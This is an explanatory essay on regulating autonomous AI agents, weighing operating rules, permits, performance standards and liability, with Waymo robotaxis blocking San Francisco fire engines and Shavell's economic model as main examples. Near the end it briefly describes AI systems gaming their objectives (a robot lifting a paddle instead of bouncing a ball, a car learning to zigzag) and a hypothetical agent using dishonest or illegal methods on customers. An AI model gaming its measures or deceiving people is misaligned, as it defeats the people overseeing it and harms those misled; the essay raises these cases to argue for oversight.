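# Operating rules versus liability for harm in governing autonomous AI agents

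## Operating rules, performance standards and liability

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each step. Older examples include driverless cars and trading algorithms, and newer ones include software agents built on language models, which book flights, write code or move money. Governments have two basic ways to limit the harm agents do. They can set operating rules, which specify in advance what an agent must or must not do, such as a speed limit or a spending cap. Or they can rely on liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Permits, performance standards and a few other tools lie between the two.

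### A driverless car outside a fire station

On June 5, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in front of a fire station on Powell Street in San Francisco and kept Engine 2 from leaving for an urgent call. A Waymo employee tried to override the car, which took more than two minutes to move, according to one of 55 fire department reports that Mission Local (2023) published. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine there for over eight minutes.

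Suppose that on June 5 the engine was heading for a burning building, and the delay increased the owner's losses from the fire. The consequences would depend on which legal tool applied.

California already has an operating rule for this spot. Its vehicle code, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids anyone to stop or leave a vehicle, "whether attended or unattended", within 15 feet of the driveway entrance to a fire station. The rule applies as soon as the car stops, so the city has to show only where the car stood, not that an engine was waiting, that the company was careless or that anything burned. There is an exception for a car that stops to avoid a conflict with other traffic or because a police officer directs it to. The penalty is civil, as the digest to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2491* (2016) notes, and small. The City of Sacramento charges $35, none of which goes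 to the owner of the burned building.

Parking rules can be enforced without a driver, so they are easy to apply to robotaxis. Waymo received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 a ticket, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The number of tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, though the service was also growing fast. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of citations is enough to motivate one.

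A permit gives the state a stronger means of enforcement. It is official permission to operate, and the state can attach conditions to it and restrict, suspend or revoke it. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). If that condition had applied on Powell Street and Waymo had answered late, the DMV would have needed to prove only the late answer. It could then have limited the size of the fleet, or where and in what weather the cars drive. The resulting loss of business can far exceed any parking fine, but the building's owner again receives nothing.

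A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the means to the operator. A regulator might allow no more than one blocked emergency vehicle per million miles. The stop on June 5 would count towards that rate but would not breach the standard by itself. The regulator would have to prove the rate before it could penalise the company. San Francisco could not have proved such a rate in 2023. According to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), Waymo and its rival Cruise did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or got in the way of emergency crews, so the city had only its own firefighters' reports.

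Performance standards are attractive because they let companies choose how to meet them. One company might use better maps and another more remote staff. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected on these grounds to an early draft of a California bill, arguing that the draft replaced performance-based standards with rigid prescriptions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the bill became law in September 2026, with fines of up to $10,000 for robotaxis that block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Both Powell Street stops were much shorter than that.

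Regulators who can specify neither the conduct nor the result often impose a management requirement, which is a duty to have a process. Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans as well as a licence, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These duties apply before any car reaches the fire station, and the company bears their cost even if its cars never block a fire engine. If a car does block one, a regulator would have to show that the plan was missing or inadequate, or that the company ignored it. The incident would be evidence of that, but a car can block the station even when the company has a good plan.

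The last of the regulators' tools is the recall, a formal correction of a safety defect across all affected vehicles, often by a software update. In the United States, if the maker will not act voluntarily, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A single two-minute stop would probably not meet that standard, but a pattern of incidents might, and in July 2026 the agency announced that it had found one. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The agency summoned the developers to meetings and held its enforcement powers in reserve. In a recall, the maker pays to repair every car with the fault, including those that have not been involved in an incident.

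### Who pays for the burned building

The owner can get compensation only through liability. The ordinary form is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The closest precedents involve trains.

On the evening of September 6, 1923, a Southern Pacific freight train of 44 cars lost steam and stopped across the streets leading to a shipyard in Oakland. The engineer took the engine away and left the cars standing for an hour and three quarters. When a fire broke out in the yard, firemen had to climb through the train and fight it with the yard's inadequate hose. The firemen's own equipment arrived half an hour late. A jury sided with the railway, but the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Hanlon Drydock & Shipbuilding Co. v. Southern Pacific Co.* (1928).

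The opinion did not finally decide liability, but it covers most of what a claimant has to establish. The shipyard had to show that the railway was careless, and an unexplained blockade of a crossing was enough initial evidence of that. It also had to show that the delay caused the loss. There was evidence that the fire was still confined to a rubbish pile when the firemen reached the tracks, and experts testified that a prompt response could have saved most of the property. Finally, the shipyard had to put a figure on the damage, though a reasonable estimate would do. The railway could argue that the shipyard was careless too, because of its rubbish and poor hose.

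The owner of our building would have a harder time. An expert would have to say how much difference two minutes made, and any evidence of carelessness would be in Waymo's engineering records.

An otherwise strong claim can fail if the defendant wasn't careless. In *Walker v. Missouri Pacific Railway Co* (1915), a train crew stopped across a street in Wichita, Kansas, because broken brake rigging was dragging on the track and could have derailed the train. The stop delayed the fire department by three or four minutes, and a jury found that without it the firemen would have saved some of the plaintiff's property. A city ordinance banned trains from stopping on that street at all, but the Supreme Court of Kansas threw out the judgment against the railway and ordered a new trial, because the railway owed nothing if it had stopped to prevent an accident. The court read the same exception into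 the ordinance, so applying an operating rule that looks absolute may still require some judgment. A robotaxi company would surely try this defence, since engineers commonly design driverless cars to stop when something goes wrong.

Strict liability removes the defence by making a party liable for the harm it causes, whatever care it took. Under strict liability, the Wichita railway would have had to pay whether or not a brake had broken, but only if the owner proved the delay, the damage and the link between them. That may be difficult to prove for a two-minute delay.

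Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm caused by a defect in its product, so the claim focuses on the car rather than the company's conduct. The owner would have to identify the defect, perhaps software that failed to recognise a fire station driveway or a design that left firefighters unable to move the car themselves, and would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. If the claim succeeds, the manufacturer pays, even where another firm runs the fleet. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes NHTSA's July letter, which called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency". A claimant would cite that phrase, although a regulator's letter to a whole industry does not prove a defect in one car.

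### Harms that nobody sues over

In May 2023 a driverless car blocked the crew of another San Francisco station as they left for a dumpster fire. The dispatcher cancelled the call. Nobody could sue because nobody had suffered a loss, yet the car had blocked the station just as surely as the one on Powell Street.

Conduct can break an operating rule whether or not harm follows. Speed limits work this way. In the 1930s Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, limited streetcars to 15 miles per hour in business and school districts. The ordinance came before the Supreme Court of California only because of an accident in 1936, after which a jury awarded the plaintiff $7,500. But any streetcar going 20 in those districts broke the ordinance, even if it hit no one. Enforcement can therefore begin before anyone is injured.

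Operating rules can also address harm that is spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. An idling ban, for example, forbids drivers to leave the engine running for more than a few minutes while parked. Exhaust from ten thousand cars worsens the air for a whole city, even though the exhaust from any one of them does no measurable harm to anyone. A resident with asthma could not show which driver was responsible, and the harm she suffered from any one of them would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. An inspector can enforce the ban just by timing parked cars. Some of the trouble robotaxis cause is of this kind. No passenger will go to court because a robotaxi held up a full bus for a minute.

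Rules that reach this far are also imprecise. The 15-foot rule applies to a car that stops for ten seconds while the fire engine is out, but not to a car that stops 20 feet away at an angle that keeps a long truck from turning. Liability can cover the second car because a court judges the conduct afterwards, so nobody has to anticipate it.

### What counts as a deployed AI agent

An AI system is an agent if it can act without a person approving each action, however capable it is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as fully autonomous when it can make decisions and carry them out without human approval. California similarly defines autonomous driving technology as technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). That excludes a car that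 keeps its lane while the driver watches the road. A chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send is not an agent either, but the same model is one if it can access the mailbox and send emails freely. An agent is deployed once it is in real use and can affect people outside the firm that built it, including people who never chose to deal with it, such as the firefighters on Powell Street.

Software agents have more room to choose than cars do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The agent chooses how to do this, and some of its methods may be dishonest or illegal. Neither the user nor a regulator can list all of those methods in advance, which makes it hard to govern agents by operating rules alone.

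### Why agents strain both tools

Human drivers who obstruct emergency crews risk fines and even jail, as NHTSA reminded the industry. A robotaxi has no driver to charge, so the penalty falls on a company, for which a fine that would hurt someone on an ordinary wage is negligible. Violations of California's new law carry only financial penalties. They are expressly not crimes, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, and a city attorney or county counsel has to bring a civil action.

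Agents also come in identical copies. People make their mistakes mostly independently, but if one car in a fleet can't handle a situation, the others probably can't either. Conklin (2026) writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars reportedly stalled more than 1,500 times, and dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for a company to help. Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which supported the new law, but that interest would hardly account for the scale of the failure. Failures this large also make liability less effective. If many copies do serious damage at once, the claims may exceed everything the company owns. Because the company cannot pay in full for the harm it could cause, the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Copying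 also has a benefit, because a single software update can correct every car overnight, which is impossible with human drivers.

Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act faster, and on a larger scale, than people can follow. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, so an inspector who checks the log the next morning, or a court that hears the case later, is too late to stop them. In such settings an operating rule has to run as software, like the pre-trade controls in financial markets, which automatically check orders and can block them before they reach the market. The mismatch in speed took another form on Powell Street, where the car stopped by itself and people needed eight minutes to undo the stop.

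Control of an agent may also be split among several firms. Waymo both develops its driving system and runs a fleet, but with software agents, one company (the developer) often trains the model, others adapt it, and another firm or person (the deployer) uses it. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. A rule that applies to one party may therefore require something only another can do. Negligence has the same problem because it depends on what a party could foresee and what precautions it took, and Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable.

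That worry seems somewhat overdone. In *Houren v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co* (1908), an Illinois case about freight cars that kept firemen from a fire, the court held that a careless party can be liable without having foreseen the particular injury, so long as injuries of that character were foreseeable. A developer can know that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if it may have no way of knowing that the agent will delete one customer's records on a given Tuesday. It is still difficult to find out which of the firms knew of the risk and which could have prevented the harm.

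No single tool handles all these problems, and real regimes combine several. California's 2026 regulations alone include permits, a safety case and violation notices to manufacturers, and people who suffer harm can still sue. The practical question, which economists have also studied formally, is which tool to use for which problem. For the Powell Street stop, a fine is easy to impose, but only a lawsuit can recover the cost of the building. Permits and recalls do more than either to address the other cars running the same software.

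## Economic theory on when to use rules and when to use liability

Economists who study accident law usually prefer the legal tool with the lowest total cost, counting spending on precautions, the harm that still happens and the expense of running the legal system. They treat compensation as a separate goal, partly because victims can buy their own insurance. This approach does not address whether the owner of the burned building is compensated, but it suits the question of how careful a robotaxi company will be the next time one of its cars comes near a fire station.

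### Shavell's four determinants

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account in two papers that he circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four factors that determine whether rules or liability work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, contains the mathematics and many examples.

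Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator could. Shavell's example is someone chopping down a tree in the backyard, next to a neighbour's garage. That person knows more about the tree than a safety agency does, and will use that knowledge if a mistake means paying for the garage. This advantage is small when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with speeding past a school or carrying explosives through a tunnel. It can reverse when judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise that a private party lacks.

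The threat of a lawsuit is weaker if the injurer could not pay. A hotel fire or a burst dam can cost more than the owner has, and the owner has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that amount. The threat is also weaker if victims are unlikely to sue. Someone with lung cancer may not know whether to blame a workplace, medical X-rays or neither, and some harm is spread so thinly that no victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. A regulator can act in all these cases because it does not have to wait for a victim with a claim.

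Liability tends to cost less to administer than rules, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator has to check people who will never hurt anyone. But rules are sometimes cheaper. For example, an inspector can easily see whether a smokestack is tall enough, while a million separate lawsuits over the smoke would be extremely expensive.

The answer is mixed for the robotaxi on Powell Street. Liability is favoured because Waymo knew far more than the city about why its car had stopped, and its parent company could pay for the loss of almost any building. But blocking a fire engine usually gives no one a reason to sue, and a parking ticket takes little effort to issue, which favours rules.

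### The model

Shavell's model covers the first three determinants. An operator spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The expected total cost is therefore

x + p(x)h

and the ideal amount of care makes this sum as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar. An operator that could do more harm should take more care.

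Under liability, an operator considers only its own costs. Victims sue with probability q, and an operator with assets y cannot pay more than y, so it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the operator can always pay in full, the two formulas are the same, and the operator takes ideal care without any regulator. Otherwise it behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. More dangerous operators still take more care than safer ones, but only until the harm reaches the value of their assets. Beyond that, extra danger has no effect on how they behave.

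The regulator in the model can enforce its rule perfectly but can't tell how dangerous each operator is. It knows only how harm varies across operators, so it has to require the same care from all of them. Its best choice is the level of care that would be ideal for an operator of average dangerousness. Safer operators then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

A rule therefore works better than liability if suits are rare enough, if operators' assets are small enough, or if operators are similar enough for one requirement to fit nearly all of them, and liability works better otherwise. A government can also use both, and each operator then takes either the required care or the care that liability induces, whichever is greater. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would with a rule alone, because the most dangerous operators will exceed it anyway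 for fear of being sued.

Using rules and liability together is best across a wide range between two extremes. A rule is unnecessary when liability works perfectly, and liability adds nothing when it is so weak that nobody does more than the rule requires. Shavell derives these results for strict liability but notes that they would be essentially the same under negligence.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator that spends x (in, say, thousands of dollars) on precautions has an accident with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x). An operator that spends nothing is certain to have an accident, one that spends 3 has a one-in-four chance, and one that spends 11 has a one-in-twelve chance. Half of the operators would cause harm of 16 in an accident, and the other half would cause harm of 144. All of them have enough assets to pay for any harm they cause.

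With this formula, ideal care is the square root of h, minus 1. The safer operators should spend 3, for a total cost of 3 + 16/4 = 7, and the more dangerous ones should spend 11, for a total cost of 11 + 144/12 = 23. The average total cost is 15, the lowest any legal system can achieve.

A regulator that cannot tell the operators apart has to base its requirement on the average harm, which is 80. The best uniform requirement is √80 − 1, or about 7.94, which gives an average cost of 16.89.

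| Legal system | Care taken if harm is 16 | Care taken if harm is 144 | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Best uniform rule | 7.94 | 7.94 | 16.89 |
| Liability, victims sue half the time | 1.83 | 7.49 | 15.97 |
| The same, plus a minimum of 3 | 3 | 7.49 | 15.73 |
| Liability, victims sue a tenth of the time | 0.26 | 2.79 | 26.83 |

If victims sue after only half of all accidents, operators treat harm of 16 as 8 and harm of 144 as 72, so they all take too little care. Liability still works better than the uniform rule because it leads the dangerous operators to spend much more than the safer ones. Adding a minimum of 3 improves the result further by raising the safer operators to their ideal level, without affecting the dangerous operators, who already spend more.

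If victims sue only a tenth of the time, liability alone performs badly, with an average cost of 26.83. The regulator's best choice is then to require spending of 7.94 again. Neither kind of operator would spend more than that to avoid lawsuits, so the average cost is 16.89 with or without liability. In this example, liability alone is better than the best rule if victims sue more than about 38% of the time. Below about 33%, the uniform rule is the best policy, and adding liability does not reduce the average cost.

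In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best rule used alone requires $86.12 of care. When assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%, the best combination of rule and liability requires at least $70 of care, which affects only operators whose harm would be below about $13,000. When assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, liability adds nothing to the rule. These limits on liability may seem mild, but ideal care in the example varies only from about $69 to $92, so a single requirement suits almost everyone.

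The example so far assumes that operators know everything relevant about their own risks. Shavell also considers a danger whose size only the regulator knows, which adds $0, $10,000 or $20,000 to the harm from every accident. The operators have to guess, and on average they guess $10,000. If the added harm is actually $20,000, the best minimum alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is $0, the regulator should set no minimum, because the operators are already more careful than they need to be. An agency that collects incident reports from every robotaxi company could have the same advantage as Shavell's regulator, since it may see a pattern in failures that each company has seen only once.

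### Operators that cannot pay

Now consider the worked example when victims always sue but every operator has assets of only 36. The safer operators behave as before because they can pay for the harm of 16 that their accidents cause. The dangerous operators are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay in full for the harm of 144 that theirs cause. They treat it as if it were 36 and spend 5 on care instead of 11, which raises their total cost from 23 to 29. The average total cost is now 18, which is worse than under the uniform rule.

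A negligence rule reduces the problem. *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell's survey of the field, shows that an operator whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm may still take full care under negligence, though it would not under strict liability. Suppose a dangerous operator has assets of 40. If it spends 11 on care, a court will find that it took reasonable care, and it pays no damages. If it spends less, its lowest possible total cost is about 11.65, with 5.32 spent on care and 6.32 in expected damages, so it spends the 11. However, the court has to know that 11 is the right amount, while under strict liability it would only have to measure the harm.

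Governments have several other remedies for operators that cannot pay:

- They can make a richer party answer for the harm, as employers already do for their employees. This works best when the richer party can influence how the work is done.
- They can bar firms with few assets. That also excludes some small firms whose work is worth more than the harm they would do.
- They can require liability insurance. Shavell warns that this improves care only if insurers can observe precautions and charge accordingly, which is far from certain for AI agents. If they can't, compulsory insurance makes operators less careful, because someone else pays.
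- They can tax the risk itself. A firm with $100,000 could never pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but if the damage has a 1% chance of happening, it could pay a tax of $10,000.

Criminal penalties are another possibility, since people with no money can still fear prison. If a robotaxi caused harm, prosecutors would have to find a responsible person inside the company.

### Negligence when nobody knows the standard

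Negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do, and this drawback does not depend on anyone's assets. In the worked example, a dangerous operator that spends 11 on care still causes expected harm of 12 per trip. It would bear the full 23 under strict liability, but under negligence it bears only the 11, so it will make any trip worth more than 11 to it, even though the trip costs society 23. Operating rules usually have the same drawback. A speed limit, for example, doesn't discourage a company from doubling the number of cars it runs.

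Negligence also depends on operators knowing what a court will expect of them, and with a new technology they often don't. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) finds that this uncertainty can lead firms to take either more or less care.

In the worked example, a dangerous operator should ideally spend 11 on care. Suppose it thinks a court is equally likely to demand 10 or 12. Spending 12 removes all risk of paying damages. Spending less leaves at least an even chance of paying them, and the best of those options, spending 10, costs about 16.5 once expected damages are included. The operator therefore spends 12, slightly too much. Now suppose the court is equally likely to demand 3 or 19. The average is still 11, but avoiding all risk of damages now costs 19. The operator does better to spend about 7.5, which is too little, and accept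 an even chance of losing in court, for a total expected cost of about 16.

In a working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give car accidents as an example where firms and courts knew the standard well, and genetic engineering as one where they did not. Software agents are surely closer to genetic engineering in the 1980s, because courts don't have decades of precedent on how much testing an agent needs before a company lets it move money.

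A minimum set by a regulator helps when uncertainty makes firms careless. Courts rarely treat compliance with a regulation as a full defence, but a firm can assume that they won't require less care than the regulator does. Because the firm can no longer hope for a more lenient verdict, it takes more care, often more than the minimum. The regulator should therefore normally set the minimum below the ideal level of care. Shavell reaches the same conclusion without assuming any uncertainty about the standard. When firms are already too cautious, a binding minimum makes matters worse. The original proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz closed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1998) by adding what they call a mild premise.

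### The cost of writing and enforcing law

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asks whether lawmakers should settle the details of a law in advance by writing a rule, such as a speed limit, or enact a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care," and let courts decide what it means after someone has acted. (Kaplow's standards are open-ended commands, not performance standards.) Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to obey a standard has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again in every dispute.

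The choice therefore depends heavily on how often similar cases arise. Suppose a detailed rule costs $1 million to research and write, and $100 per case after that. A standard costs almost nothing to write, but $1,100 per case. The rule becomes cheaper after a thousand cases. Waymo has received thousands of parking tickets in San Francisco, and a hearing on reasonable care for each one would have been impractical. An unusual accident that may never happen again is better left to a court.

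Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. He also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. Simple rules can cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, as the 15-foot rule at fire stations does, and critics often blame this on rules in general. But a rule can have as many exceptions as a court would recognise, if someone is willing to write them and the people who must obey it can keep track of them.

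Negligence can cost less to enforce than regulation because courts check for precautions only after harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. A fire does $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers cut the chance of one from 4% to 1%, which saves $3,000 on average. Under regulation, an inspector checks every restaurant for sprinklers, at $500 each. Under negligence, every restaurant installs sprinklers to avoid having to pay $100,000 after a fire. A court then checks only the 1% of restaurants that have fires, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

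Random inspections narrow the cost gap but don't close it. If the fine for having no sprinklers is also $100,000, the city has to inspect at least 2% of restaurants to make installing them worth the $2,000. That costs an average of $10 a restaurant, twice as much as negligence. Shavell concludes that courts can afford to examine conduct in more detail than inspectors can. He still sees a use for inspectors, because restaurants may be unable to pay damages and victims may be unable to prove what caused their injuries.

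Donald Wittman, whose 1977 article Shavell cites, described the choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For road safety, inputs include speed and following distance, and outputs are crashes. Police who watch for speeding have to observe many safe trips. Courts have to examine only the trips that ended in a crash, but they miss reckless driving that didn't cause one.

AI agents may shift the balance toward rules because they can record their own inputs. If a computer can check an agent's log against a spending cap for a fraction of a cent, waiting for harm before checking saves almost nothing. This applies only to rules that a computer can check. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but an expert may still have to decide whether a careful agent would have done so.

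### Can the conduct be specified, and can the result be measured?

Companies face a similar choice with their employees. They can tell people what to do and watch them do it, or pay for results. Organisation theorists, among them William Ouchi in the 1970s and Kathleen Eisenhardt in the 1980s, reduced the choice to whether the employer can specify the right behaviour in advance and whether it can measure the outcome.

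*When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) applies these questions to automated vehicles. Stopping at a stop sign is easy to specify, so the paper recommends controlling that behaviour directly. Nobody can write a complete rule for merging into traffic, because the right moment depends on what several other drivers are about to do. But it is easy to tell whether the car merged without a collision, so the paper recommends controlling such tasks by their outcomes. Many tasks call for both kinds of control.

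Di and colleagues focus mainly on how engineers train cars, but the same questions help in choosing among legal tools. If lawmakers can specify the conduct but can't trace the harm, an operating rule, such as an idling ban, is the natural choice. If they can't specify the conduct but can measure the result, they can use a performance standard or liability. A performance standard requires a reliable rate, which takes a lot of driving to establish when the outcome is as rare as a fatal crash. Liability requires only one accident, but someone has to connect it to a particular defendant. If lawmakers can both specify the conduct and measure the result, they can choose whichever tool is cheaper to enforce.

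The hard case is an activity whose steps cannot be prescribed and whose results cannot easily be measured. Some of what software agents do is of this kind, including Kolt's example of the agent told to make $1 million, since customers it has misled may never find out. Ouchi's example was a research laboratory. He thought such organisations had to rely on choosing people who shared their aims and on building a common culture. Regulators cannot do quite the same with software, but they can come close by setting management requirements for how a company trains, tests and supervises its agents.

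Both people and machines find ways to improve a measurement without doing the job it is meant to measure. Di and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to bounce a ball on a paddle and instead tried to lift the paddle with the ball resting on it. In another experiment, researchers trained a car to control the speed of traffic, and it learned to zigzag across the lanes. A company judged only on how often its robotaxis block fire engines could improve its score by keeping the robotaxis out of whole neighbourhoods. A regulator that uses performance standards therefore probably also needs a few operating rules to forbid the worst shortcuts.

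### Objections

Shavell assumes that regulators lack information but always mean well. Real regulators may give in to the industries they oversee, or leave a rule in place long after the technology has changed. Shavell accepts that interest groups influence the choice of legal tools, but they influence liability too. In 1957, for example, Congress limited how much the American nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

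The worked example suggests that regulatory capture does the most damage when victims rarely sue, which is also when a government has the best reason to rely on rules. If an industry persuades the regulator to abolish its minimum, the average cost rises from 16.89 to 26.83 when victims sue a tenth of the time. When they sue half the time, it rises only from 15.73 to 15.97, because liability still provides most of the incentive to take care. A minimum that is too high can also be costly. When victims sue half the time, requiring 7.94 instead of 3 raises the average cost to 16.89, a bigger loss than having no minimum. A regulator that expects its rules to become outdated should therefore err on the low side, provided that liability works reasonably well.

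Courts also have weaknesses. They are slow, and they judge a decision after learning that it ended badly, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Slow courts can still deter carelessness, because a company that expects to pay damages in five years has a reason to be careful now, if it expects to still be in business. But a lawsuit does little to stop harm that is already under way.

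Hindsight matters mainly under negligence, where a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Kolstad and colleagues show that firms will take excessive precautions if they expect courts to demand too much care. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide how much care was reasonable, though they can still make mistakes about what caused the harm and how large it was.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that because courts make mistakes, firms cannot predict verdicts, and this risk may keep them out of a business that would have benefited everyone. They argue that a government can encourage such activity by setting safety standards in advance, and that in some situations a firm that meets the standards should be immune from lawsuits. Shavell disagrees about immunity. He argues that regulators cannot practically examine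 as many aspects of conduct as courts can, so a firm that follows every regulation may still have been careless in some way that no inspector checked. The disagreement depends largely on whether courts' mistakes or regulators' omissions do more damage. With a new technology, both are likely to do a lot of damage, which makes full immunity hard to justify early on.

Automation weakens one of the main arguments against rules, which is that uniform rules are inefficient in Shavell's model because operators differ. The cars in one fleet differ far less than human drivers, who vary in eyesight, reflexes and habits. If all the operators in the worked example did harm of 80, a rule requiring 7.94 would be ideal for each of them, and liability could not improve on it. Identical copies could also fail together and bankrupt the company, which is another reason to prefer rules.

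Even cars that run identical software can cause different amounts of harm depending on where they drive. A car that stops for two minutes on an empty road does no harm, but one that does so outside a fire station might delay a fire engine long enough for a building to burn down. The company usually knows more than the regulator about how the harm varies from street to street. The variation is even greater for software agents, since customers can use the same model to sort photographs or to run a payroll.

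A regulator with only a few fleets to oversee, however, doesn't have to treat them all alike. It can study Waymo individually, which it cannot do for every driver in California, and attach conditions to Waymo's permit that would make no sense for another company.

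## Speed limits, idling bans and accident liability for human drivers

A regulator that oversees millions of drivers has to give nearly all of them the same rule, and it seldom learns whether the rule was good. Economists could evaluate the changes Congress made to American speed limits, however, by comparing roads where the limit rose with similar roads where it didn't.

### What happened when states raised speed limits

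In 1974, after the first oil crisis, Congress capped speed limits at 55 mph on every highway in the country to reduce oil imports. In April 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and in December 1995 it repealed the cap.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied the 1987 change. Most eligible states raised their limits, but seven in the Northeast kept 55. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that where the limit rose by 10 mph, average speeds rose by only 2.5 mph, but fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. In the 21 states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours, or a little over 14 years, for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

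To judge whether this was a good trade, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $6,300 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Together they would pay $6.3 million to prevent one expected death, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used, in 2000 dollars. By that standard, the time saved was worth only about a quarter as much as the lives lost. That is an average, and states differed widely. The time saved per life lost was worth $4.75 million in California and $5.41 million in Oregon, so the higher limit looks much more reasonable there.

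Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, examined those two states and Washington more closely. Within each state, he compared mainly rural interstates with similar roads that kept the old limit, because driving conditions in New Jersey are a poor guide to those in Iowa. He also had hourly speed measurements and records of accidents, air pollution and births.

A 10 mph increase in the limit raised actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph, and the faster drivers sped up by about as much as everyone else. In Oregon and Washington, the 1987 increase raised the rate of fatal accidents on rural interstates by 44% and the rate of all accidents by 14%. The 44% estimate is imprecise because fatal accidents are rare. Oregon's rural interstates averaged only 24 a year from 1985 to 1987, and given the standard error for the two states combined, the true increase could be anywhere from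 about 15% to 80%. But chance is unlikely to explain the accident results as a whole. When van Benthem repeated the analysis with imaginary changes to the limit six to ten years later, only 4 of 75 tests gave a stronger result than the real change.

An increase of 44% is still a lot for 4 mph. A car going 64 mph has about 14% more energy than one going 60. If the chance that a crash kills someone rises in proportion, and there are also 14% more crashes, fatal accidents should increase by about 30%, which is well within the margin of error of the 44% estimate.

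Whether the higher limit was worth it depends heavily on which harms a government counts. The table gives van Benthem's break-even values of a statistical life, in 2006 dollars. Raising the limit makes sense only if a government uses a value below the one shown.

| Costs counted | Break-even value of a life |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | $5.08 million |
| The above, plus non-fatal accidents | $3.70 million |
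| The above, plus fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
| The above, plus harm to fetuses and infants | $1.96 million |
| The above, plus harm to adults' health | $0.87 million |

The last row is the least certain, because it relies on other researchers' estimates of how pollution affects adults. Even without that row, the higher limit cost $345 million a year and brought $156 million in benefits.

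For a driver who considers only their own time, fuel and risk, the break-even value is $6.02 million. Many people would therefore gain from driving faster, even though society as a whole would lose. Drivers bear much of the danger themselves, since about half of fatal highway accidents involve a single vehicle. But they don't pay for the harm their exhaust does, or for injuries to people in other cars unless somebody sues.

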